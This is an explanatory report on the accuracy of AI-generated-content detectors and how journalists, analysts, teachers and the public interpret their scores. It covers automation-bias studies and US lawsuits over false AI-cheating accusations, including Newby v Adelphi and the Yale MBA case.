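A single good detector can still be better than several mediocre ones that agree. Ali also ran 400 of the images through Hive's commercial detector, which caught 84% of the AI images and flagged none of the 200 real photographs. Requiring flags from at least two of the four detectors raised the share of AI images caught to 89%, but also flagged four real photographs. Someone who wants to avoid false accusations would do better with Hive alone, although zero errors in 200 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up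 to 1.8%. Ali did not test whether one classifier with a stricter threshold would match the two-flag rule. The false-positive rates come only from photographs at least a decade old.

Provenance checks are a better second source because they don't depend on what a picture looks like. OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in 36 of the 200 AI images and in none of the real photographs. A match is therefore strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, and it doesn't repeat a classifier's mistakes. A missing watermark is almost no evidence that an image is real, since the tool found none in 82% of the AI images. OpenAI apparently began adding the watermark during the week the sample covers, so the tool should find it in a larger share of later images.

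Shared mistakes also make it less reassuring when several detectors find no sign of AI. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. Six image generators each made a counterpart to every photograph. The researchers then asked four general-purpose AI models which images were real. None of the models called a real photograph synthetic, but all four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Four models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would all have missed the same fake only 9.9% of the time. Suppose a journalist has a photograph with an even chance of being AI-made, and all four models call it real. If their errors were independent, the chance that it was fake would be 9%. With the measured errors, the chance is 28%.

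People and models made much less similar mistakes. In a separate part of the study, 136 people without forensic training judged the same kinds of image without seeing any model's answer. One person judged a picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes to be fake, reasoning that nobody would serve them together. All four models had labeled it real with high confidence, citing its natural lighting and texture. A person who considers whether a scene makes sense uses evidence that a second classifier is likely to miss.

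### What each reader can check

| Reader | Evidence besides the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Account records, links between accounts, matches with known files | Often points to abuse, not to AI |
| Journalist | Sources, witnesses, place and time of filming, other footage | Takes time, and private recordings leave little to check |
| Teacher | Drafts, a conversation, writing done under supervision | Honest students may lack drafts, and others can fake them |
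| Member of the public | Published sources, a provenance check, their own judgement | Rarely has access to the author or the original file |

Analysts have the most data. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues held workshops with 43 trust-and-safety experts and described the tools platforms already use in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026). Some classifiers evaluate an account instead of a post. Other systems compare an upload's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with those of known illegal or extremist files. In early 2024, one database that platforms share to fight terrorism held over 2.3 million hashes, covering 408,000 distinct items. A match is strong evidence that an upload is a known file, but hashes are little help against a generator that can produce a new image every time.

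Account data also lets analysts avoid the question of whether a person or AI wrote a post. A seller who takes money for goods and never sends them is breaking the rules even if a chatbot wrote the messages. A detector's flag may lead an analyst to the account, but the payment complaints can justify suspending it. A teacher whose course forbids AI can't avoid the question, because using AI is itself the offence.

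Journalists can trace a clip back to the event it supposedly shows. They look for witnesses and connected footage, compare landmarks with satellite images, and estimate the time of filming from details in the picture. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes these checks. Both work for WITNESS, a human-rights group that helps people use video as evidence. The group also runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspicious recordings from journalists, fact-checkers and civil-society groups to media forensics specialists. The specialists analyse the files with tools that most newsrooms lack, and WITNESS explains the results and their limits in plain language.

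Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they found confidence scores hard to interpret, and the force's cases show why newsrooms need help with them. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors. The detectors contradicted one another, and one labeled the original as manipulated. The force's specialists, who had better tools, concluded that the deepfake was manipulated. In another case, even the specialists' tools disagreed about an image. The teams then traced related accounts, looked for images in the same style, and established that the image was authentic. Human experts also caught a false positive from one of the force's own detectors, on a recording of Ghana's president before an election.

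When two detectors disagree, one result can count for more than the other. Suppose the imaginary detector flags a clip and an equally good, independent detector doesn't. The likelihood ratios are 90 and about 0.1, which together multiply the odds by about 9 and raise a 50% chance that the clip is AI-made to 90%. The flag counts for more because these detectors miss AI-made items ten times as often as they flag human-made ones. But journalists rarely know the error rates of free tools on compressed clips, so in practice disagreement is mainly a reason to look for other evidence.

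The force cannot settle every case. Some of its specialists declined recordings whose quality was too low, and its tools were inconclusive on a walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan. When a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, the specialists confirmed that it was authentic. They found this hard to support with evidence, because it is harder to prove that nobody manipulated a recording than to point to a manipulation. Because anlen and Wojciak give no overall error rate for the force, its cases show useful methods but not how often its conclusions are right.

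Audio is the hardest medium for a newsroom to verify. A recording of an alleged private phone call has no landmarks to check, and a search for earlier copies finds nothing. Fact-checkers may therefore have to depend on a detector, even though Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* cites a 2023 analysis in which audio detectors performed much worse on recordings unlike their training data.

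Teachers can question the student directly. Lakehead University's *AI Detection Tools & Academic Integrity Investigations* suggests asking whether students understand the submitted work, can explain how they researched it and can answer basic questions on the subject. Sometimes the student gives a legitimate explanation and the instructor dismisses the allegation. But a student may answer poorly for other reasons, such as nerves, or may study an AI-written essay well enough to discuss it. The conversation therefore tests authorship less directly than understanding, which may be what the teacher most needs to check if the assignment was meant to teach the subject.

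Karr and colleagues recommend considering any flag alongside the drafting history and punishing students only where a person also finds a lack of effort. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends planning to combine take-home assignments with in-class or supervised writing so that the two can be compared. A teacher can then run the detector on the supervised essay too. If it flags that one as well, the student's natural style probably explains both flags, and the first is very weak evidence of AI use.

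A gap between a student's marks at home and in an exam is weaker evidence. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2020 study of 648 students in two online courses, where average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam supervision than in earlier, unsupervised groups. The study predates ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect other kinds of cheating, but stress and differences between the groups could also have contributed. A 15-point drop in a supervised exam may simply be the usual effect of the format.

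Members of the public usually have only the item, and perhaps a caption. They can search for other reports of the same event or run a provenance check on an image. If they suspect a columnist of using AI, they can run some of the columns that person wrote before ChatGPT existed through the same detector. A flag on the old work would suggest that the detector is reacting to the writer's style. Few people about to post a screenshot of a score are likely to do this.

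The public's own judgement adds little to a detector's flag. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of photorealistic fake faces and concludes that untrained people often do about as well as chance on high-quality fakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, untrained people called 65.4% of the fakes synthetic, but also 35.8% of the real photographs, so their suspicion had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. They wrongly rejected just over half of the real receipts, often because creases and warped paper looked wrong to them. If a member of the public checks a suspicious-looking picture where 1% of pictures are AI-made, and the imaginary detector flags it, there is a 62% chance that AI made it. Without the suspicion, the chance would be 47.6%. Both are far below the 95.2% needed to justify naming someone.

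### What people do with a verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, tested how people respond to a deepfake detector. They recruited 400 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 390. Each participant judged two sets of 32 faces, with a detector's verdict beside every face. The researchers told participants that one detector had a 3% false-positive rate and the other 30%. In fact there was no detector, and the verdicts were right for exactly half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones.

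Participants agreed with 53% to 63% of the "synthetic" verdicts and 67% to 74% of the "real" ones, depending on how the detector was described and whether they had first read about harm from deepfakes. The verdicts contained no information, so people who ignored them would have called a face synthetic about equally often after either one. But participants were 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to call a face synthetic after a "synthetic" verdict than after a "real" one. The verdicts influenced participants even though their agreement rates may look like healthy scepticism and they rated their trust in both detectors below the middle of the scale.

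The stated error rate made little difference to how often participants followed the detector. If half of the faces are fake and a detector catches 90% of them, its flags are right 97% of the time with a 3% false-positive rate, but only 75% of the time with a 30% rate. Participants who had not read about harm followed 59% of the "synthetic" verdicts from the supposedly better detector and 53% from the worse one. Those who had read about harm followed 57% from the better detector and 63% from the worse one. Website operators who print a detector's false-positive rate beside each score therefore can't assume that readers will use it correctly. The study tested only faces, and its participants had nothing at stake.

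People also trusted "real" verdicts more than "synthetic" ones. Among participants who had not read about harm, this preference was stronger for the detector with the higher stated false-positive rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people assumed a detector so ready to flag images would rarely miss a fake. That could be true of two versions of one detector with different thresholds, but the participants had no information about misses. In the earlier newsroom example, trusting clean results more than flags would be a mistake, because clean results were wrong more often.

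In a more realistic test, most journalists first checked videos using established sources and other traditional methods, and turned to a detector when they ran into an obstacle such as a lack of time. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* describes the test, a role-playing exercise called "Dungeons & Deepfakes" that was modelled on Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers gave 24 American journalists breaking-news scenarios with videos to verify and access to DeFake, a detector the team had built for journalists. Participants chose what to check and whether to publish. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact.

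A few journalists relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. Stopping the checks at that point is risky, particularly after a clean result. The team later ran the scenarios with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the importance of the story and explicit suspicions affected how journalists used the tool. The sessions showed automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The exercise shows in detail how journalists make decisions, but 24 people in a role-play aren't enough to estimate reliably how many would make the same mistake at work.

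Software that combines evidence can also rely too heavily on a detector's score. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) tested an automated fact-checking system with and without a deepfake detector. In one example, the detector labelled a manipulated or synthetic image as real with high confidence, and the system accepted a false claim despite the evidence against it. A newsroom that gives an AI assistant both a detector's score and its reporters' findings may therefore get a conclusion that gives the score too much weight.

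Other experiments found people too reluctant to follow a machine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short statements about events such as surgery or a car accident were true. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. On a 100-point scale, participants' ratings were an average of 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when it called a statement a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called one truthful. They adjusted its most confident accusations the most.

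This reluctance made the results worse. The accurate lie detector had a 90% chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, but the final judgements of participants who used it had only a 76% chance of doing so. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, dislike the social consequences of accusing someone and overestimate their own ability to spot lies. The effect of confidence is less certain than the general reluctance to accuse. A confident verdict lies near the end of the scale, so a moderate answer will be further from it than from a less confident verdict. The interaction between confidence, accuracy and accusation also disappeared when the researchers included 120 participants they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

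The two experiments can be reconciled, because participants moved part of the way towards a verdict whether it was worthless or usually right. They therefore followed bad verdicts too much and good ones too little. The lie-detection result gives some reason to hope that people who see a flag will hesitate before making an accusation. But Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, in which participants who chose to see a lie detector's prediction followed its accusations more often than those who saw it automatically. Someone who pastes a journalist's article into a public detector has also chosen to see a verdict, and may be less hesitant than the average study participant.

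In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, participants trying to identify fake news written by the early model GPT-2 relied on ChatGPT more than on other participants. But when the researchers repeated the experiment in 2025, participants relied more on linguistic experts than on ChatGPT. Their performance improved mainly when they followed good advice.

Warnings are not a simple fix for misplaced trust either. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites research suggesting that warnings about manipulated content can make people more likely to call an authentic clip fake without helping them recognise deepfakes. Warnings with this effect make people suspicious more often without raising the likelihood ratio, so their suspicion is no better evidence that a clip is fake.

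### Does training help?

A common argument for restricting access to detectors is that trained readers will interpret the scores better. No controlled experiment appears to have tested this by showing detector scores to trust-and-safety analysts and comparing their decisions with those of untrained people, or with their own decisions without a score.

The closest evidence comes from *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), in which two investigators with law-enforcement experience evaluated six public tools on a total of 250 images. Three were AI classifiers that return a verdict and a score. The other three were forensic tools that highlight possible traces of editing and leave the interpretation to the user. The forensic tools caught most fakes but led to many false alarms, while the classifiers missed more fakes but led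 to fewer false alarms. The investigators also judged the images themselves, without knowing which were fake, and were more accurate than any of the tools. When they disagreed with a tool, they were usually right.

This suggests that an experienced investigator has good reason to overrule a free detector. The study doesn't establish that training caused the difference, because it had only two investigators and no untrained group. It also didn't test whether seeing a wrong score would have changed the investigators' minds. The results for the forensic tools are also a warning, because an investigator had to turn the highlighted traces into a verdict, and even professionals apparently found those traces misleading.

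Loconte and colleagues cite research in which people with relevant professional experience, such as police officers, were not significantly better than others at the related task of detecting lies. Structured interviews and scoring methods, however, can raise accuracy to around 70%. If the same is true of AI detection, a platform would gain more from a fixed procedure for checking flags than from hiring experienced analysts.

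*GenAI Mirage* (2023) discusses "impostor bias", the habit of suspecting that authentic recordings are AI-made. It recommends shielding forensic analysts from irrelevant information, training them about bias, and using detectors to check their suspicions, but it does not test these measures. A platform could combine these ideas by having analysts record a judgement before they see the score. The judgement and the score would then be closer to independent, and the platform could measure how often seeing a score changes a correct judgement into a wrong one.

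There also doesn't appear to be a controlled experiment on teachers shown detector scores, but a large experiment on grading tests whether teachers correct a machine's mistakes. As Silicon Canals reports, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. In one version, the marks on the page added up to eight points, but the score was five. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either an AI system or a colleague. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the gap in grading fairness was 22% larger when an overly harsh score was labeled as AI-generated.

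The teachers in that experiment could find the mistake by adding up the marks. A teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" has no such calculation to check, so a wrong detector score should be harder to correct. But acting on a flag means accusing a student, and the reluctance to accuse that Loconte and colleagues found could make teachers more careful with a flag than with a harsh grade.

Teachers' experience of reading student work is also a weak safeguard. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) describes two studies in which neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably tell ChatGPT's texts from students'. The experienced teachers did slightly better, but both groups were overconfident in their judgements. A teacher who says that an essay "didn't sound like" the student may therefore add little to the detector's flag. Comparing the essay with the student's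 in-class writing would be a better test.

Vendors tend to assume that teachers will make such checks. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, said in Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) that his company's detector is not "a punishment tool" and that teachers should always follow up with students. The advice is sound, but the grading experiment gives reason to doubt that it is enough. A school could require this follow-up, for example by refusing to consider a misconduct report whose only evidence is the score.

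For now, the case for giving analysts more access than the public is stronger if it rests on their account data and their ability to investigate before acting than if it rests on how well they read a score. Those advantages don't depend on training, although training may also help.

### Reasons shown with a score

Some detectors highlight suspicious passages or explain their verdicts, which gives a reader something to examine. Whether this improves decisions depends on the reader and the explanation. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reviews earlier experiments with automated fact-checking, in which a program judges whether a claim is true. In one experiment, explanations that highlighted influential words or gave similar examples didn't change how true people thought a news story was, but made them more likely to follow the program when it was wrong. In another,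 written explanations helped lay people identify false information but didn't help journalists.

A detector's explanation can make a wrong verdict more persuasive because it may describe the text accurately without being good evidence of AI use. A detector might correctly report that an essay has even sentence lengths and few unusual words. But if careful second-language writers produce that pattern about as often as AI does, it is little evidence that one of them used AI. Highlighted sentences don't corroborate the score, because they only show the same detector's reasons for it, so a teacher who treats them as separate evidence is counting the same evidence twice.

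Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about the explanations they need. They wanted to follow a program's reasoning, see the specific evidence it used and learn where it was uncertain or lacked information. They also wanted explanations that would let someone else repeat the check. A fact-checking program can meet that standard by linking to a document that contradicts a claim, but a detector that works only from style has no such document. It can show which words raised the score, but a reader who repeats the check will only get the same detector's score again.

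For images and video, an explanation can sometimes lead to independent evidence. If a tool marks one part of a picture as altered, a journalist can look for another photograph of the same scene and compare that part. For an essay, a highlighted paragraph can at least give the teacher something to ask the student about, such as where an argument came from. In both cases the explanation is useful because it shows the reader what to check next, but the reader still has to do the checking.

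## False accusations in schools and universities

When a teacher reports a flagged essay, the outcome for the student depends on who checks the flag and how. Schools and universities do most of this checking in private, but a few students and parents in the United States have sued, and the rulings and news reports describe what the schools did and did not check.

### Orion Newby and Adelphi University

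Orion Newby enrolled at Adelphi, a private university in Garden City, New York, in August 2024. He has a diagnosis of level 2 autism and joined Bridges, Adelphi's support programme for autistic students. His case is the best documented because a judge reviewed the papers and set out the events almost day by day in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026).

On 7 November Newby handed in an essay for a course on world civilisation, after getting help from a Bridges tutor. Ten days later the professor gave it a zero. When they met on 20 November, the professor asked whether Newby had written the essay with Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also generate text. Newby said no. The professor reported him to Adelphi's academic integrity officer the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100% and adding that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, though not to produce the essay. According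 to Newsday, someone at the university also thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student.

Newby sent written objections that day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and he reported that both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. On 3 December the integrity officer told him that the professor had found him responsible. If he didn't attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days, the university would block him from registering for further courses.

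The professor then wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to look at the file and make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim a second time. He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and had not used AI. Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining that he had received neither a fair hearing nor an adviser. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal and wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence good enough.

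Newby's penalty was only a workshop, but the finding stayed on his record. According to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, his parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion. In July 2025 he brought a case under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies and institutions such as universities. When the case is against a private university, the court decides whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, without retrying the accusation.

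Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled on 28 January 2026 that Adelphi's finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason". In her view, the professor's email undermined the report on which the case depended. The integrity officer hadn't considered the results from the other two detectors, although Adelphi's code of conduct requires findings to follow the weight of the relevant information. The code also promises students an adviser of their choice, but Newby never had one. Adelphi argued that the case fell only under its separate code of academic integrity, which contains no such promise, but Marber found nothing in the code of conduct that exempted plagiarism cases. She also objected that the same person had issued the finding and decided the appeal. She ordered Adelphi to expunge the record and rescind the sanction, but didn't award Newby the tuition and costs he had also requested.

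News and legal summaries describe this outcome in conflicting ways. CBS News reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI, but Marber made no finding on who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. The law firm Steptoe's guidance for institutions, *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, places the decision "at the motion to dismiss stage". The timing is correct, because Adelphi had asked the court to dismiss the case and hadn't yet filed a formal answer. But Marber considered the papers complete enough to decide the whole case, so she refused the dismissal and granted Newby's petition in the same decision. Newby won on procedure, so a university with the same score might have kept its finding if it had offered an independent appeal and allowed an adviser in the room.

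The evidence was thin on both sides. Turnitin's 100% is a share of the text, not a measure of the model's certainty. The faculty group also had little to review. Plagiarism consultant Jonathan Bailey told The College Fix (*Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*) that a person can trace a traditional plagiarism report to the matching source and confirm or reject it, but can't do this with an AI detector.

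The parents' two results deserved some weight, but how much depends on the detectors' error rates, which nobody in the case seems to have known. If the flag came from the imaginary detector in a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, it was 90.9% likely to be right. Two clean results from equally good detectors with independent errors would cut that probability to 9%. If each of those two detectors missed half of all AI text, it would fall only to 72%. The parents also chose which detectors to use, and a family that tries enough of them will usually find one that clears the essay. Even so, a 72% chance that AI wrote the essay is a weak basis for a disciplinary record.

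The Bridges tutor who had worked with Newby on the essay could have given better evidence by describing how he wrote it. Marber's account does not mention anyone at Adelphi asking the tutor. Newby has said that his disabilities and the tutoring both shape his style, so the university's own support may have contributed to the polish that made the essay look suspicious.

### A low score in Maryland

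Michigan Public reported that a Maryland pupil lost marks in 2025 after a detector gave their assignment a score of 30.76%. At most settings, a detector wouldn't flag a text with that score. If the score was the probability that AI wrote the text, a human author was more than twice as likely as AI. The chance of AI would fall below 5% if the vendor had calibrated the detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts and AI wrote a tenth of the class's assignments. If the score was instead the share of the text that looked AI-made, the teacher could have asked which third of the assignment that was.

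Neither reading justifies a lower mark without further evidence. A detector's false-positive rate doesn't include mistakes made by people who treat a low score as a flag. A school that buys a more accurate detector will still have this problem if its teachers see raw percentages.

### The Yale exam

Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur in Yale School of Management's executive MBA program, took a four-hour final exam in spring 2024. Students could use their books but not the internet or AI. A teaching assistant first noticed his answers because of their length. Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, which reprints parts of a court opinion, gives the assistant's reasons: the exam had one of the highest scores and ran to 30 pages, while almost all the others had fewer than 20. The assistant conceded that a student could in theory write that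 much in four hours.

A professor then ran the answers through GPTZero, which rated several as likely AI-made. He also gave exam questions to ChatGPT and found that at least one of Rignol's answers overlapped substantially with its response. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) adds that Rignol had done relatively poorly on the question where AI tools were least helpful. The professor asked for a referral to the school's Honor Committee. Yale had gathered more evidence than Adelphi before making a formal accusation: an unusual exam, a detector's score, a comparison with ChatGPT and uneven marks.

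Each of these is weaker evidence than it looks. Every class has a longest exam, and a strong student may well have written it. Overlap with ChatGPT is evidence of AI use only to the extent that honest answers overlap less, and two competent answers to the same finance question will have a lot in common. Yale could have compared all 72 exams from the course with the same ChatGPT responses, without using a detector. If Rignol's answers had been far closer than anyone else's, the overlap would have been much more persuasive.

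The committee's chair wanted the original file of the exam Rignol had submitted as a PDF. Yale asked him for the "Word" version on 30 July and several times in August. At his hearing on 8 November, Rignol explained that he had no Word file because he had written the exam in Apple Pages. According to eDiscovery Today, he sent the Pages file within an hour of the committee's request. The committee also wanted him to come back with his laptop, and he asked whether he could do so the following week. That evening, the committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI.

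After Rignol appealed, a deputy dean asked the committee to reconvene and rule on the AI allegation itself, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*. The committee found that he had used AI, citing the similarity to ChatGPT's responses, and gave him an F for the course.

Those are the school's findings, but Rignol denies using AI. No court has tested the many allegations in his February 2025 lawsuit. He says that administrators pressed him to confess and that one dean raised the possibility of deportation. He also says that he couldn't see key evidence before the hearings, and that Yale's own policies rule out tools like GPTZero because they wrongly flag non-native English speakers. He also alleges that the school was punishing him for his conservative political views.

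In May 2025, Judge Sarah Russell refused to reinstate the student in an AI cheating suit against Yale while the case continues. She ruled only that he hadn't shown irreparable harm, since money could compensate him later if he won. *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (Steele, 2025) reported that the exchange of evidence stopped that November while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the suit. By August 2026, the case had grown to 13 counts and 125 docket entries, and no trial was imminent. One judge suggested in court that a cooperative professional would have explained after the first few emails that he used Pages.

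Whatever Rignol did in the exam, his heaviest penalty came from the investigation. Yale suspended him for a year over an exchange about file formats, which was either confused or, if the committee was right, deliberately evasive. Nearly everyone recommends asking a student for drafts after a flag, but this is safe for honest students only if the school specifies what it wants ("the original file, in whatever program you used") and doesn't treat a slow answer as an offence in itself.

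### Palo Alto and Hingham

A sophomore at Palo Alto High School in California handed in an essay on Arthur Miller's play *The Crucible* in October 2025 and submitted it to Turnitin two weeks later. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reports that his teacher said Turnitin's AI score was 76% and that the school had him redo the work in person. The district had no general policy on AI, so teachers handled suspected cases on their own.

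His father sued in federal court, claiming that the school had wrongly penalised his son and ignored its formal grading procedure. He also sought an end to in-person retakes. The *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that sells essay help to students, lists further allegations. One is that flags fell much more heavily on the boys in the class than on the girls, and another is that the school checked the handwritten retake with Turnitin without the family's permission.

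The family dropped the suit and the boy changed schools, Cartwright reported in *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD's claims their son cheated*, so no court will rule on these claims. The family's lawyer said that the district had responded with retaliation instead of introspection. Neither the dropped suit nor the 76% establishes that the boy used AI.

The retake is defensible, though, because running supervised writing through the same detector is a sensible way to check whether the boy's natural style caused the first flag. A school can reasonably ask for permission first. The family's objection makes more sense if the school used the retake as a penalty, replacing the first grade, rather than to find out whether he wrote the first essay.

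In an earlier school case in Hingham, Massachusetts, there was evidence besides the detector's result. According to Route Fifty's *Could Massachusetts AI cheating case push schools to refocus on learning?* (2024), Turnitin flagged a draft of a history project about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as possibly containing AI text. The two pupils who wrote it had pasted in text from an AI application, including citations to books that don't exist. They failed two parts of the project but could start again separately, and one served a Saturday detention. His parents sued, but in November 2024 a federal judge declined to raise his grade or erase the detention, finding that the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke the rules.

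GradPilot's tracker attributes this case to the teacher's judgement rather than a detector, which was roughly true by the end. Turnitin's flag gave the teacher a reason to look, and the invented books could persuade a judge who had never heard of Turnitin. Anyone, including the pupil, can search a library catalogue for a title, and the pupil can produce the book if it exists.

GradPilot also lists a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in 2025 over a preliminary exam, based on GPTZero results and faculty opinions. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. As in the Newby case, a court that reviews a university's process can uphold a wrong finding if the university followed the correct procedure, so the ruling is not independent proof of what the student did.

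### Accusations that begin without a detector

A student at the University of Michigan sued in February 2026 after instructors accused her of writing course papers with AI. The university put her on disciplinary probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and she claims that these conditions give her writing traits that "could be misinterpreted as AI". Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) quotes these details from a court order of 28 July.

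The suit reportedly names no commercial detector. According to GradPilot's summary of the complaint, an instructor found the student's formal, meticulous style suspicious, gave the student's outline to an AI system, and treated the resemblance between the two essays as proof. The student calls this method circular, and if she describes it correctly, she has a point. Two essays written from the same outline will share their structure and many of their examples, whoever writes them. The instructor had in effect built a detector with an unknown false-positive rate. Testing it on a few pre-ChatGPT essays and their outlines would have given at least a rough idea of that rate.

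A court refused her a preliminary injunction in May 2026, according to GradPilot, and the university has asked the court to dismiss the case. The court hasn't decided whether she used AI or whether the university discriminated against her.

Her case suggests that universities can't end false accusations by dropping detectors. At Yale, too, the teaching assistant was suspicious before anyone ran GPTZero. Unaided suspicion is often inaccurate too. If a teacher were only as accurate as the admissions officers studied by Isley and colleagues, about four in five accusations would be false in a class with a 10% base rate. For flags from the imaginary detector, the figure would be one in eleven. Real teachers presumably report only the cases that look worst to them, so a smaller share of their accusations should be false, but no study cited in these disputes measures how much smaller.

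A teacher who suspects a student without using a detector knows it is only a suspicion, but a percentage from a company can look like a measurement, and it is easier to put in a report. A detector also checks every essay. The Markup (2025) found that once a college has connected Turnitin to its course software, it scans every assignment by default, which puts the tool in front of instructors who otherwise wouldn't have used it. Removing the detector should therefore reduce the number of accusations, including true ones. Whether the remaining accusations would be more reliable depends on what teachers use instead.

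### Disability, language and who gets accused

The students in three of these suits say that detectors or instructors mistook something about them for a sign of AI use. Newby pointed to autism and tutoring, the Michigan student to anxiety and OCD, and Rignol to English as a second language. The Palo Alto complaint includes a similar argument about sex. No court has accepted or rejected any of these claims.

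The evidence that detectors falsely flag some groups more than others is uneven. Detectors from 2023 did badly on essays by non-native writers, while newer commercial ones showed no such gap on the old admissions essays. Those tests did not look at autism or OCD, but a bias there is plausible, since a condition that makes someone write formally and repetitively could affect every essay they hand in. A class of 25 or 30 pupils is too small to show that a detector treats boys and girls differently unless the gap is very large.

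Accused students also differ in how well they can respond. Newby's parents found two other detectors within hours and later paid for a lawyer. Autistic or anxious students may find it particularly hard to defend an essay in an unplanned conversation with a professor, and a teacher who takes hesitation as a sign of guilt would again be relying on unreliable evidence. The adviser that Adelphi's code promised could have helped a student through such a conversation.

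### Washington State University's hearing boards

On 11 February 2026, Bill Davis, a vice provost at Washington State University, told instructors in a memo that the university had cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). The university kept Turnitin's plagiarism software.

Davis reports that Turnitin checked 148,547 assessments at the university in autumn 2024 and that a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 false flags. This estimate assumes that people wrote all the assessments, and nobody identified 1,485 wrongly flagged ones. If AI wrote 19.4% of the assessments, the share of American submissions to which Turnitin gives an AI score above 80%, a 1% rate would mean about 1,200 false flags.

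The choice of false-positive rate matters more. Davis attributes a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, which says it keeps the rate under 1%. At 2%, the estimate is 2,971. It would be between about 150 and 450 if Turnitin performed as GPTZero did on old admissions essays when the researchers counted only its most confident "AI" label. The university could have narrowed this range by running a few thousand of its own essays from before 2022 through the detector.

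According to the memo, 33% of the AI cases that came before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result had no supporting evidence. The university already barred instructors from relying on a detector alone, so these cases had to fail under its own rules, but the students still went through an accusation and a hearing. Davis writes that the boards were seeing growing distress and anger among students over flags that the students said were false.

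Those numbers also give some idea of how well warnings work. Turnitin tells instructors not to act on its score alone, and Washington State University told them the same. The university's guidance for instructors, *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, cautions that detectors' inconsistency affects how much weight their reports can carry. A third of the cases still came with no evidence besides the score. Having someone check reports before the hearing and return any that contain only a score would apply the same rule without putting the student through the process.

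Another reason Davis gave for cancelling was that instructors saw the detector's result and students did not. Students therefore couldn't explain a possible problem with their work before the instructor found it.

### What instructors lost

Many instructors at Washington State objected when the university cancelled Turnitin's AI detector. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the university's faculty forum, collects their objections. The university had removed the tool mid-semester without warning. Some instructors had taken a flag as a reason to spend more time on an essay, for instance by comparing it with the student's earlier writing. They thought the university was cancelling the tool because of a misuse that its rules already prohibited. They also asked how the university had measured student distress and how representative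 the complaints were.

The forum reply conceded that the timing was poor and explained that it depended on when the subscription came up for renewal. It also accepted that instructors generally don't rely on a detector alone. That is compatible with the 33%, because most instructors may check carefully while a minority regularly send the boards detector scores with no other evidence.

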